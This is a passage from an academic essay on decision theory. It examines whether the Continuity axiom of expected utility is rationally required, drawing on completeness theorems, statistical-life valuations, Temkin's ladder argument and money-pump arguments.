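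Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proves a version for prospects over finitely many outcomes. Suppose that an agent's preferences are transitive, that every prospect is at least as good as itself, that at least one preference is strict, and that X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Then any two of the following imply the third:

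- Completeness.
- Mixture continuity.
- An Archimedean condition: if X ≻ Y, then for any Z whatever, XpZ ≻ Y for some p strictly between 0 and 1.

To see why the last two imply Completeness, suppose someone cannot compare a career in law with one in music, but prefers either to unemployment. Music is better than a gamble between law and unemployment when the chance of law is 0, but not when it is 1, because the gamble is then law for certain. So as the chance of law rises from 0 to 1, there is some probability p* at which music stops being better.

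By mixture continuity, music is still at least as good as the gamble at p*. It cannot be strictly better, or the Archimedean condition would keep it better a little beyond p*. So music is exactly as good as the gamble at p*. But law for certain is at least as good as any gamble between law and unemployment, so law is at least as good as music. This contradicts the assumption that the two are incomparable. (If the agent has any strict preference at all, a similar argument shows that two incomparable prospects must have some prospect below both or above both, so the example is not a special case.)

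Suppose an undecided agent judges careers by income and by meaning, and scores law (3, 1), music (1, 3) and unemployment (0, 0). A gamble that gives law with probability p and unemployment otherwise has an expected score of (3p, p). If the agent prefers one prospect to another when it is at least as good on both standards and better on one, it prefers music to the gamble for every p up to and including 1/3, where the two tie on income. Any increase in p beyond 1/3, however small, makes them incomparable, so the Archimedean condition fails. If the agent instead prefers a prospect only when it is better on both standards, it prefers music at every p below 1/3 but not at 1/3 itself, so mixture continuity fails. Neither policy looks like a mistake, and neither involves outcomes so terrible that no risk of them is acceptable.

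*Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2017) shows that preferences can satisfy both mixture continuity and the Archimedean condition and still be incomplete, if the Archimedean condition applies only when X ≻ Y ≻ Z, as in the table. The prospects must then fall into groups, where two prospects are comparable exactly when they belong to the same group. For example, someone might rank prospects by expected money but compare them only if they carry exactly the same chance of having a child. The person choosing between law and music doesn't fit this pattern, because unemployment is comparable with both careers but the careers aren't comparable with each other. McCarthy and Mikkola point out that people who struggle to compare two options can usually think of something better than both and something worse than both.

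Weakening other assumptions does not remove the problem. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), mixture continuity is equivalent to two related conditions, one stronger and one weaker, given Independence, even if preferences are incomplete, so choosing a weaker condition makes no difference. In *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) do not assume Independence. Instead of full Transitivity, they assume only that indifference is transitive and that a strict preference carries over to anything equally good, and they derive both Completeness and full Transitivity.

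These theorems get their force from the richness of the set of options. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, trace the result to the set's connectedness. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) credits them with a converse, that the set must be connected if every non-trivial preference that meets Schmeidler's conditions is complete. A buyer who can rank cars against cars and pianos against pianos, but not cars against pianos, may satisfy the conditions as long as cars and pianos form separate pieces of the set. Adding every gamble between a car and a piano connects the pieces. So the assumption that prospects are closed under mixture, which von Neumann and Morgenstern needed to measure utility, also helps to rule out incomplete preferences.

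Khan and Uyanık quote Schmeidler's remark that theorists assume topological conditions only "to utilize the mathematical tools", although these conditions may turn out to be very restrictive. McCarthy and Mikkola describe their theorem as an impossibility result, since anyone who accepts Independence and both kinds of continuity must also accept the much-criticised axiom of Completeness. They allow that one could instead read it as a new argument for Completeness, or even against Independence. But someone who has good reason to be undecided between a career in law and one in music has equally good reason to reject one of the two continuity conditions, even if they think every risk is worth taking if its probability is low enough.

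## Does ordinary risk-taking show that we accept continuity?

Most people seem to act on the view that any risk is worth taking at some low enough probability, though it sounds reckless when the risk is death. Alchian's candy bar example dates from 1953, and in 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* also used death to raise doubts about Continuity. By 2005, when Arrhenius and Rabinowicz published *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, practically every decision theory textbook mentioned the objection that no small gain is worth a risk of disaster.

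A typical answer appeals to what people do. Someone who says they would never risk death for a trifle will cross a busy street to hunt for a bargain, or drive off without fastening their seat belt. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* describes a pedestrian who crosses a road, notices that they dropped a £5 note on the other side, and goes back for it. Instead of carrying on without the £5 (B), they choose a gamble that will almost certainly leave them £5 better off (A) but might get them killed by a car (C). They seem to prefer ApC to B for some p below 1, which a pessimist violation rules out.

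### How much risk is a dollar worth?

Governments quantify this trade-off. The US Department of Transportation currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This is the total that 14.2 million people would pay if each paid $1 to remove a one-in-14.2-million risk of death, which would save one life among them on average. The figure doesn't assume that anyone would be willing to die for $14.2 million.

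Read in the other direction, the figure gives the risk r that a gain of $1 would offset:

r × $14.2 million = $1, so r ≈ 0.00000007, or about 7 in 100 million.

There is a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven on US roads, so this is roughly the risk of a six-mile drive. By the official figure, saving $5 on groceries is worth the risk of driving six miles, ignoring the cost of petrol.

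Agencies disagree about the right figure. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance it had issued less than two years earlier, citing "methodological deficiencies" and the appearance of inflated benefits. But the defence of Continuity requires only that the figure be finite. If the true value were ten times higher, $1 would still offset a risk of 7 in a billion.

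The official value of a statistical life can't show that everyone would trade safety for money at some rate, though. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) points out that safety affects which jobs people take and which products they buy. Economists estimate the value partly from the extra pay for dangerous work, and these estimates assume that workers make such trades. A few workers who would accept no extra danger at any wage could take the safest jobs, and the average would not reveal them.

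### From the roadside to the axiom

The example of the £5 note supports Continuity only if we assume that the pedestrian knew about the danger and accepted it for the money. We then have to infer that the pedestrian has no strict priorities, and from this that no rational person does.

Stefánsson observes that the pedestrian may not have thought about the danger at all. If so, going back is weak evidence of how they weigh death against £5. This explanation is less convincing for people who know the accident statistics and still drive to the shops, but even they may be treating the risk as zero rather than weighing it and finding it worth taking.

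Another complication is that staying put isn't safe either. The pedestrian might have a heart attack on the pavement, so the choice is between two risks of death and not between safety and danger. Suppose the chance of dying today is r = 1 in a million if they walk on and s = 1.05 in a million if they go back. Let

p = (1 − s)/(1 − r) ≈ 0.99999995.

Going back is then equivalent to a two-stage gamble. The pedestrian first faces a risk r of death, which is present whatever they do, and if they survive it they get ApC. Walking on has the same first stage, followed by B. By Independence, someone who preferred B to ApC would walk on. The pedestrian goes back, so ApC must be at least as good as B, and any slightly safer version of ApC must be better than B.

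The background risk therefore cancels out, provided that going back is more dangerous overall. If it isn't, the (survival, money) agent would go back too. For example, it would walk to the shop for a trivial gain if the exercise raised its chance of survival more than the traffic lowered it.

Money can also buy safety. An agent that cares about survival above everything else would still risk its life for a dollar if it could spend the dollar on something that reduced its risk of death by more, such as part of the cost of a smoke alarm. But many people knowingly take the risk and then spend the dollar on a candy bar, which counts against the view that they give survival strict priority.

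People who take ordinary risks may still have other strict priorities. Continuity is a claim about every A, B and C, so a single exception violates it, however many everyday choices fit it. A person might cross the road for £5 and still refuse any risk of betraying a friend for the same sum. Stefánsson gives the example of a social planner who can add one minute of happy life to an already fantastic future, at some risk of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of humanity's potential. Under Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe, the planner should refuse however small the risk. People's willingness to cross the road for £5 is not evidence about whether that refusal is rational.

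Crossing the road is also irrelevant to optimist violations, in which any chance of a prize, however small, is worth giving up something good. An everyday example of respecting continuity in that case would be someone who declines a lottery ticket because the jackpot is too unlikely.

The last step, from what people do to what rationality requires, is the weakest. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz grant that people take small risks of catastrophe for small gains, and that this may be perfectly reasonable. They cite Michael Resnik's textbook (1987), which also says that taking tiny risks may be reasonable, and they imagine a risk as small as 1 in 10 to the power of 1,000. But they argue that if someone can reasonably refuse such a risk because they think it not worth taking, Continuity is not a requirement of rationality, even if everyone satisfied it.

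Defenders of expected utility can't easily reject this point. Most people violate Independence in Allais's choices, and defenders reply that common behaviour doesn't settle what is rational. By the same reasoning, the risks people commonly take at the roadside don't prove that rationality requires continuity.

The argument does weaken one reason for rejecting Continuity. Much of the case against it rests on the feeling that no trivial benefit could be worth a risk of death. When people who feel this way learn that they take such risks every week, they could stop, but most would probably conclude that the feeling was wrong. It may come from imagining the death vividly and failing to imagine how small one in a billion is.

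### What if someone always refused?

Defenders of continuity have a better argument, based on what would happen to someone who consistently refused small risks of death. Suppose that ten times a day, for fifty years, a person turns down $1 that comes with a one-in-a-billion risk of death. They would give up $182,500 to avoid a total risk of about 1 in 5,500. At the official value of a statistical life, avoiding that risk is worth about $2,600. Applied to every errand, meal out and visit to a friend, the policy would make life unlivable by most people's standards.

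Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call it "a challenging objection", but reply that a decision can be reasonable in isolation even if it would be irrational to make the same decision every time.

This reply helps someone who refuses each $1 but would accept the whole package of $182,500 and a 1-in-5,500 risk. Such a person thinks a large sum can justify a risk of death, so they don't put survival strictly above money. But they also think a single dollar can't justify such a risk, so they need to explain where between the two sums the change happens. The same difficulty arises for any attempt to accept Continuity only for small losses.

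The (survival, money) agent doesn't need the reply, because it also turns down the package. Telling it that its policy costs $182,500 won't persuade it that it made a mistake, since it got the better deal by its own ranking. People with ordinary priorities would call the policy unlivable, which is a good reason not to want the agent's preferences but doesn't make them irrational.

### Choices near certainty

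Laboratory evidence seems to conflict with the road-crossing example, because people often give up a surprising amount to eliminate the last bit of risk. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) gave 72 people the Allais choices described earlier, with hypothetical money. In the first choice, 82% took the sure $2,400, and in the second, 83% took the slightly smaller chance of the larger prize. A difference of one percentage point in the chance of winning mattered much more when it separated certainty from risk.

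Peter Wakker, Richard Thaler and Tversky (1997) found a similar effect with insurance. They asked people about a policy with a 1% chance of not paying a valid claim. Expected utility theory, with plausible utilities, implies that a discount close to 1% should be enough, but people wanted more than 20% off the premium.

Fear seems to strengthen the effect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked participants how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of a $20 penalty, the medians were $1 and $18. *The influence of fear in decisions* (Chanel and Chichilnisky 2009) added a catastrophic outcome to lotteries and found that fear led some subjects to focus excessively on that outcome.

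Several theorists have built models to fit choices of this kind. In those of Itzhak Gilboa (1988) and Jean-Yves Jaffray (1988), the value of a prospect depends on its expected utility and on its worst possible outcome, which Jaffray calls the security level. Michèle Cohen (1992) added the best possible outcome. A simple example, with utility equal to money, is

value = 0.99 × expected money + 0.01 × worst outcome.

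The sure $2,400 has a value of 2,400. The gamble with a 1% chance of nothing has an expected payoff of $2,409, but its worst outcome is zero, so its value is about 2,385. The agent therefore takes the sure $2,400. In the second choice, both options have a worst outcome of zero, and the agent takes the gamble with the higher expected payoff, as most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did.

This agent violates Continuity. Let A be $2,410, B be $2,400 and C be nothing. The value of ApC is 0.99 × 2,410 × p, which never exceeds 2,386, so the agent prefers B for every p below 1. But the agent will risk getting nothing if A is large enough. If A is $2,500, for example, it accepts any such risk below about 3%.

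The (survival, money) agent has no such price. Strict priorities also don't explain the majority's choices. Someone who put avoiding a payoff of zero above everything else would take the sure $2,400, but would also take the 34% chance of $2,400 over the 33% chance of $2,500, because it is less likely to leave them with nothing. In the second choice, most subjects took the 33% chance of $2,500. Their choices violate Independence, so they don't support an agent that violates only Continuity.

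Security levels are also of little help in deciding whether to cross a road. A person can die while staying at home as well as while going out, so if death is the worst outcome, both options have the same security level. The agent in the example would then choose between them by expected utility alone.

Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, draws a stronger conclusion from how people respond to catastrophes. She traces the failures of expected utility to Monotone Continuity, an axiom for choices among actions whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. Under this axiom, if one action is better than another, changing their outcomes in a sufficiently small event never reverses the preference. In her framework, she proves that a ranking satisfies the axiom exactly when it is "insensitive to rare events". Her replacement axioms lead to a rule that combines expected utility with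 an extra response to extreme events, and she considers this rule rational.

"Insensitive" is a technical term here and has a weaker meaning than it seems to. An agent that values its life at $14.2 million demands 1.4 cents to accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death, which is a small response but in proportion to the risk. And if the fact that people cross the road doesn't show that it is irrational to refuse such a risk, then frightened refusals in an experiment don't show that it is rational.

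### A jump or a steep curve?

These subjects may not even violate Continuity. In the shock experiment, the price they would pay to avoid the shock rose by only $3 between a 1% chance and a 99% chance. If the price followed the same straight line below 1%, it would be about $6.97 as the chance approached zero. People would presumably pay nothing to avoid a shock that couldn't happen, so the price must either jump at zero or fall very steeply just above it. Only a jump would violate Continuity, and the experiment can't show whether there is one because it tested no probabilities between zero and 1%.

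Steep curves are easy to construct. Drazen Prelec (1998) proposed that people treat a probability p as if it were

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent with α = 0.65 values ApC at w(p)·u(A) + (1 − w(p))·u(C). The table gives the weight it puts on C.

| Actual risk of C | Weight the agent gives it | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 20 | 5 times |
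| 1 in a million | about 1 in 8,000 | 126 times |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 700,000 | 1,400 times |

As the risk shrinks, the ratio of its weight to its probability grows without limit, but the weight itself still falls to zero. So for any A, B and C, some risk of C is small enough to accept, and the agent satisfies Continuity despite reacting strongly to very small risks.

Testing smaller probabilities would rule out some curves but never all of them, since a curve's steepest drop can always lie below the smallest risk tested. In 1998 Olivier Chanel tested a risk of one in a billion. He asked 64 people to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and to say whether they would swallow one for money. He repeated the experiment in 2009. Blasco and Chichilnisky's *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* gives the payment as $220,000 and reports that expected utility does not fit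 the results of such experiments.

At the official value of a statistical life, $220,000 is more than 15 million times what the risk is worth. Someone who weighs risks in proportion to their probability and refuses the pill must value their life at more than $220 trillion, roughly twice what the world economy produces in a year. It is hard to believe that anyone who drives to the shops values their life that highly, but the sum is finite, so refusing the pill is compatible with Continuity.

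## Can one accept continuity for small losses and reject it for catastrophes?

A person who turns down the one-in-a-billion pill might still accept Continuity when the worst possible result is a small loss, and reject it only when the worst result is death or ruin. Larry Temkin (2001) found both parts of this position compelling but argued that they are very hard to combine.

Temkin's example is a series of annual incomes that falls from above $1 million to zero, one dollar at a time. A large enough chance of gaining a dollar surely makes up for a risk of losing one. But someone near the top might think that no chance of an extra dollar, however large, justifies any risk of losing everything. Temkin argued that anyone who accepts continuity in all the cases where only a dollar is at risk must also accept it where everything is.

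### From small losses to ruin

Four outcomes are enough to show how the argument works: R1 (ruin), R2, R3 and R4 (the best). Suppose they are equally spaced, meaning that R2 and R3 are each exactly as good as a coin flip between the outcomes just above and just below it.

1. R3 ∼ a coin flip between R4 and R2.
2. R2 ∼ a coin flip between R3 and R1.
3. R3 ∼ a gamble with a 1/2 chance of R4, a 1/4 chance of R3 and a 1/4 chance of R1.
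4. R3 ∼ a gamble with a 2/3 chance of R4 and a 1/3 chance of R1.

Lines 1 and 2 are easy cases, because each flip risks a fall of only one rung. Replacing R2 in line 1 with the coin flip from line 2 gives line 3. This step assumes that indifference is transitive. It also assumes substitution of equivalents, the principle that swapping a prize for an equally good one leaves a gamble equally good.

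Line 4 follows from line 3 by Independence. The gamble in line 3 gives a 1/4 chance of R3 and a 3/4 chance of another gamble, G, which yields R4 two times out of three and R1 otherwise. If G were better than R3, Independence would make the whole gamble better than R3, and if G were worse, the whole gamble would be worse. Since the whole gamble is exactly as good as R3, so is G.

The agent has therefore gone from risking one rung at a time to accepting any risk of ruin below 1/3 to gain one rung. On a ladder with n equal steps, the same reasoning implies that the second-best outcome is as good as a gamble with a 1/n chance of the worst outcome and otherwise the best. If Temkin's ladder starts at exactly $1 million and every dollar counts equally, someone earning $999,999 should risk losing everything to gain $1 whenever the chance of loss is below one in a million. People usually value a dollar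 more when they are poor, which lowers the acceptable risk but never to zero.

Temkin's own proof was faulty. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call it "worse than question-begging" because he gave every outcome a numerical utility and set the utility of each gamble equal to its expected utility. These assumptions already guarantee Continuity for any three outcomes, without a ladder.

Their replacement proof assumes only Continuity in the easy cases, the substitution of equivalents, and the transitivity of indifference. It stops at the equivalent of line 3, where the second-best outcome is as good as a compound gamble that includes a risk of the worst. With five outcomes, that risk is (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″), where p, p′ and p″ are the chances of getting the better outcome in the three easy cases. Each of these chances is below 1, so the risk is above zero. This conclusion falls short of Continuity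 for the extreme case, but it is just as hard to accept, because the most the gamble can offer is a move from the second-best outcome to the best.

Karsten Klint Jensen (2012) proved the stronger result that, as Stefánsson puts it, Continuity for neighbouring outcomes implies full Continuity, given Independence and transitivity. Jensen also observed that this result depends only on the order of the outcomes, whereas Temkin's puzzle depends on the size of the gains and losses. The outcomes "alive with $2", "alive with $1" and "dead" are neighbours if they are the only outcomes on the list, but nobody who puts survival first would find Continuity easy to accept for them. Temkin's argument requires a sequence of outcomes in which every step is small enough for Continuity to be plausible.

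### Where the chain might break

One could deny that such a ladder exists. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider the idea that good outcomes are infinitely better than disasters, so that no finite number of small steps leads from one to the other. They also consider ranking goods strictly and counting a loss as slight only if it affects a lower-ranked good. On this second view, the (survival, money) agent faces no such ladder, because it scores survival as 1 or 0 and the drop from 1 to 0 isn't slight.

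Most goods come in more than two amounts, though, and one can measure even survival in days. Someone who could live another 40 years has about 14,610 days left. Losing one day is a small loss, but losing all 14,610 means dying today. If every day counts equally and continuity holds for small losses, a person with 14,609 days left should accept any risk of dying today below 1 in 14,610 to gain one more day. To avoid this conclusion, the person has to treat losing some particular day as different in kind from losing the day before.

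Rejecting substitution of equivalents, which Allais's cases put in doubt along with Independence, doesn't solve the puzzle. Those cases depend on a large gap between the best and worst prizes, whereas a variant of the proof only replaces an outcome with a gamble between its immediate neighbours. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also give a proof that doesn't use substitution. On the four-rung ladder, R2 is slightly worse than R3 and exactly as good as a coin flip between R3 and R1, so the coin flip is also slightly worse than R3. If Continuity holds whenever the differences are slight, for gambles as well as for outcomes, then R3 is as good as some gamble between R4 and the coin flip, and that gamble carries a risk of ruin.

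They conclude that continuity fails in some of the easy cases. At some point down the ladder, the outcomes change from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. A person guaranteed a satisfactory outcome just above that point may reasonably refuse to risk it for a small improvement, even though the possible loss is also small.

Someone who accepts Continuity for some losses and rejects it for others can still satisfy the other three axioms. Suppose they regard $30,000 a year as the least they need for a satisfactory life. They rank prospects by expected income, counting any income above $30,000 as $30,000, and break ties by total expected income. Among incomes a dollar apart, Continuity then fails only at $30,000, where they won't accept any risk of getting $29,999, however small, for a chance at $30,001.

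But this person also refuses a nearly certain $1 million because it carries a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing a dollar and ending up with $29,999. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend refusing such a risk only when the possible improvement is small. They mention Peter Vallentyne's objection that it is irrational to attach so much significance to a boundary between outcomes that differ so little. They reply that people also care whether an outcome is good or bad, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, not only how far it is from the alternatives. This is a fair reply for someone deciding whether to risk a life they find satisfactory, but it is much less convincing when only the last dollar of a salary is at risk.

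### The chain without Independence

Since Stefánsson rejects Independence, he asks whether the puzzle survives without it. He considers agents who, when no risk is involved, want as much as possible of something that varies smoothly, such as lifetime income or social welfare. He assumes that they accept two kinds of trade-off between gambles:

- *Downward trade-off.* If the worse prize in a gamble drops by one rung, some larger chance of the better prize makes up for the loss.
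- *Upward trade-off.* If the better prize rises by one rung, some change in its probability makes the new gamble exactly as good as the old one.

Downward trade-off makes the chain very short. R3 is as good as a coin flip between R4 and R2. If the worse prize drops from R2 to R1, some larger chance of R4, such as 2/3, compensates. So R3 is as good as a gamble between R4 and R1. With more outcomes, the same step can be repeated until the worse prize is the worst outcome.

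So far, the result covers only gambles whose better prize is one step above the sure outcome. This already contradicts the view that no small gain justifies a risk of catastrophe. By also assuming upward trade-off, Stefánsson derives Continuity for any three outcomes.

The argument still assumes that indifference is transitive. According to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, Temkin left his readers with the impression that transitivity had to be rejected. They call rejecting it "a desperate measure". Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, suggests that it wouldn't help much either. His similar chain runs from two years of torture through ever milder but longer pains to a hangnail that hurts for an enormous number of years. If a much longer duration can outweigh a slight drop in intensity when we compare neighbouring pains, it should also do so when we compare each pain with the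 torture. It then follows, without transitivity, that enough years of hangnail pain are worse than the torture.

The same reasoning applies to gambles. Suppose that whenever some chance of R4 justifies risking one outcome, some larger chance of R4 justifies risking the next worse outcome. Then if some chance of R4 justifies risking R2, some larger chance justifies risking R1. This argument does not use transitivity.

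Stefánsson finds downward trade-off hard to deny for agents of this kind, because there is always an outcome only a tiny bit worse and probabilities can be adjusted as finely as one likes. But someone who rejects Continuity for catastrophes will deny downward trade-off only where the worse prize goes from bad to catastrophic, insisting that no increase in the chance of the better prize compensates for that step.

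Without Independence, such a person has to deny downward trade-off at that point. Rejecting the easy case there is not enough, because the chain can start near the top of the ladder, where every outcome involved is safe, and downward trade-off will extend it to the bottom. Stefánsson therefore restricts both principles to cases where the worst outcome is not catastrophic. The restricted principles are consistent with refusing to risk a catastrophe for a small gain.

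### Distance continuity

Refusing every risk of catastrophe, whatever the gain, may seem too strict. So Stefánsson proposes a condition he calls distance continuity, under which a risk of catastrophe can be worth taking only if the possible gain is large enough. He measures gains by rank. With n outcomes ranked from worst to best, the gain from the j-th outcome to the k-th is large enough if (k − j)/n is at least some threshold.

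His example has ten outcomes, O1 to O10, and only O1 is catastrophic. The threshold is 0.7, so a gain must be at least seven ranks.

| Sure outcome | Better outcomes worth some risk of O1 | Better outcomes worth no risk of O1 |
|---|---|---|
| O2 | O9 and O10 | O3 to O8 |
| O3 | O10 | O4 to O9 |
| O4 to O9 | None | All |

Full Continuity holds among the nine outcomes that aren't catastrophic. Stefánsson acknowledges that counting ranks is a crude way to measure gains, since the steps between outcomes may differ in size. A better measure of distance could replace it.

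No measure of distance would make the compromise compatible with Independence, however. Suppose that O3 to O10 are equally spaced and that someone with O3 would accept a risk of up to 1% of O1 to get O10. Then:

- O3 ∼ a gamble with a 99% chance of O10 and a 1% chance of O1.
- O4 ∼ a gamble with a 1/7 chance of O10 and a 6/7 chance of O3.

Now offer this person a gamble that gives O4 with probability 693/694 and O1 with probability 1/694. Replacing O4 with the equally good gamble gives

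- a 99/694 chance of O10,
- a 594/694 chance of O3, and
- a 1/694 chance of O1.

The chances of O10 and O1 add up to 100/694 and are in the ratio of 99 to 1, so together they amount to a 100/694 chance of playing a gamble exactly as good as O3. The remaining 594/694 is a chance of O3 itself. So the whole gamble is as good as O3, and the person should accept any smaller risk of catastrophe to move up from O3 to O4. But under distance continuity they may not accept any risk of catastrophe for that gain.

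By accepting a 1% risk of the catastrophe to gain seven steps, the person treats falling from O3 to the catastrophe as being as bad as 693 steps up are good. By Independence, the same comparison must hold in every other gamble. Someone with O9, for example, would fall 699 steps, so they should accept any risk below 1 in 700 to reach O10. Unequal steps or a different acceptable risk would change these numbers, but full Continuity would still follow as long as some gain on the ladder justifies some risk of the catastrophe and Continuity holds among the other outcomes.

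An agent that keeps Independence must therefore hold either that no gain among the safe outcomes is worth any risk of the catastrophe, or that every such gain is worth some risk of it. Stefánsson can accept this result because he had already rejected Independence on other grounds, but anyone who also rejects it has to answer the money-pump arguments for that axiom.

Even without Independence, the compromise gives odd results near certainty. Someone with O4 for certain won't exchange it for O10 with a one-in-a-trillion risk of O1, even though O10 is six ranks better than O4. Stefánsson also doubts that everyone who rejects Continuity would accept his proposal. Some may feel that once things are good enough, no improvement, however large, justifies a risk of catastrophe. He finds this view too extreme.

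### A boundary that nobody can locate

If Continuity fails at some small step, we should be able to ask which one, but nobody who worries about ruin can name the dollar at which it begins. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz compare the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. Each easy case of Continuity likewise seems true because none is clearly false. On one well-known theory of vagueness, it is true that Continuity fails somewhere on the ladder, but not true of any particular step that it fails there.

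Kurtulmus, in *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains why people accept each trade in a series even if they would reject the series as a whole. To compare two outcomes, people often have to redescribe them with vague words such as "disabling" or "easy to ignore", and nobody can tell exactly when such a description stops applying.

Vagueness explains why the easy cases are so tempting, but it doesn't give an agent complete preferences. An agent that can compare every pair of prospects either would or would not take some risk of $29,999 to move from $30,000 to $30,001, and likewise at every other rung. If its preferences are discontinuous for the whole ladder and satisfy Transitivity and Independence, Continuity fails at a definite rung. Someone whose boundary is vague is more likely to have no settled preference near it, and so to violate Completeness as well.

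Treating satisfaction as a matter of degree only moves the boundary. Suppose an income is not satisfactory at all up to $20,000, becomes steadily more satisfactory up to $40,000, and is fully satisfactory from $40,000 up. Someone who puts the expected degree of satisfaction first will not give up a sure $40,000 for a gamble that pays either $40,001 or $39,999, however small the chance of $39,999, even though $39,999 is 99.995% satisfactory. If instead every extra dollar made an income more satisfactory, Continuity would hold for any three incomes on the ladder, but the person would have no reason to reject the hard case.

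A proposed boundary can also seem less plausible once it is specified. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, discusses Dale Dorsey's view that no amount of relief from headaches is as valuable as a project such as becoming a philosopher or a trombone player. Daskal would put up with a headache if the only remedy threatened such a project. But he thinks that taking the remedy makes sense once the risk is small enough, and that people who take painkillers act as if they agree.

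That is a good reason to doubt this particular boundary, but it doesn't show that every boundary is a mistake. The chain argument proves that anyone who rejects Continuity for the whole ladder, while keeping the other three axioms, must also reject it for some three neighbouring outcomes. The person with the $30,000 line does this, and the proof doesn't show any contradiction in their preferences. Calling them irrational requires the further premise that a slight difference can never matter so much. Pummer finds this kind of hypersensitivity very implausible, and it is hard to disagree when the difference is a single dollar. But that is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and under the other three axioms agents can make such judgements for themselves.

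## Why can discontinuous preferences not be led to a sure loss?

A money pump would be a fairer test than the opinion of most people, who would call a strict line at $30,000 a mistake but don't rank money this way themselves. It judges an agent by the agent's own ranking. Money pumps work against agents that violate Independence, but none is possible against an agent that violates only Continuity, at least in decision problems with finitely many steps.

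### How a violation of Independence costs money

Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they prefer a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, since either could leave them with nothing and the first has the bigger prize. Let A be the sure million, B the even chance of $3 million and C nothing, and let p be 2/3. This person prefers A to B, but prefers BpC (B with probability p, otherwise C) to ApC, which violates Independence.

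Suppose they already own BpC in the form of a die roll. If the die shows 1 to 4, they get B, and if it shows 5 or 6, they get nothing. An exploiter explains what will happen:

1. Before the roll, the exploiter offers to go away for $100, payable however the die lands.
2. If the person declines and the die shows 1 to 4, the exploiter will offer to swap B for A.

The person reasons backwards. They prefer A to B, so they would accept the swap after a roll of 1 to 4. Declining to pay now therefore amounts to choosing ApC, the 2/3 chance of $1 million. Paying gets them BpC minus $100, which they prefer, so they pay. But they could have kept BpC for free by declining both offers. Whatever happens, they end up $100 poorer than if they had done that, even though they knew the whole set-up in advance.

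The argument assumes that a person with a strict preference will pay some small amount to act on it. Gustafsson calls this assumption Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. It differs from the Continuity axiom because it concerns amounts of money rather than probabilities.

The person loses money because after the roll they will want to abandon the plan they liked best before it. They could avoid the loss by sticking to the plan anyway, which is called resolute choice. Gustafsson replies that they would then be acting against the preference they have at that point, which he considers irrational.

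### The same trap with a different victim

The (survival, money) agent can face a similar situation. If a coin lands tails, the agent dies and leaves nothing. If it lands heads, the agent gets a gamble that pays $1 million but carries a one-in-a-million risk of dying with nothing. Before the toss, an exploiter offers to go away for $1, payable by the estate if necessary. If the agent declines and the coin lands heads, the exploiter will offer to swap the gamble for guaranteed survival and $100.

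| Plan | Expected survival | Expected money |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the exploiter to go away | 0.4999995 | $499,998.50 |
| Decline both offers | 0.4999995 | $499,999.50 |
| Decline to pay, then swap on heads | 0.5 | $50.00 |

On heads, the agent would take the swap, because it prefers certain survival to a 0.999999 chance of survival. So before the toss, it can choose only between the first plan and the third. It prefers the third and declines to pay. Before the toss, it also ranks the third plan above both of the others, so it does not adopt a plan that it will later want to abandon.

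The exploiter still does very well. On heads, the agent gives up a gamble worth nearly $1 million to avoid a risk of death valued at $14.20, using the official US value of a statistical life. But this is not a sure loss, because once in a million times giving up the gamble saves the agent's life, and the agent puts survival first.

### Why no finite tree can do it

This result doesn't depend on the numbers. In a finite decision tree, a plan specifies what to do at every choice. An agent that reasons backwards first works out what it would do at the last choices, then uses those predictions to settle the choices before them, and so on back to the start. If the agent has lexicographic expected utility and the chance events have known, positive probabilities, the plan it reaches is at least as good, by its own ranking at the start, as any other plan in the tree.

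The proof works back through the tree in the same order:

- *Final outcomes.* There is nothing left to choose, so the claim is trivially true.
- *Chance events.* Suppose the claim holds for every point that might come next. Any rival plan is then a gamble over continuations, each at most as good as the agent's own continuation from the same point. Replace the rival's continuations with the agent's, one at a time. By Independence, none of these replacements makes the gamble worse, so the agent's plan is at least as good as the rival.
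- *Choices.* Suppose again that the claim holds for every point that might come next. A rival plan has to take one of the available branches, and it can do no better there than the agent's plan for that branch. The agent takes the branch with the best plan, so by Transitivity it does at least as well as the rival.

Ties do no harm, because the agent can choose either of two equally good options without making its plan worse.

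The agent can plan to refuse every offer, since forcing it to trade would be robbery. The plan it chooses is therefore at least as good as refusing every offer. A soured version of what it would have had by refusing is worse than that, so the agent never ends up with one. It also avoids any other sure loss, because Independence implies that a plan with a worse outcome than another in every possible state is worse overall, and the agent doesn't choose it.

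The proof that an agent can avoid a sure loss uses Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but not Continuity. Completeness guarantees that the agent can pick a best branch, Transitivity extends the comparison across its choices, and Independence extends it across chance events. Gustafsson's own argument for Continuity therefore has to rely on losses that are only nearly certain.

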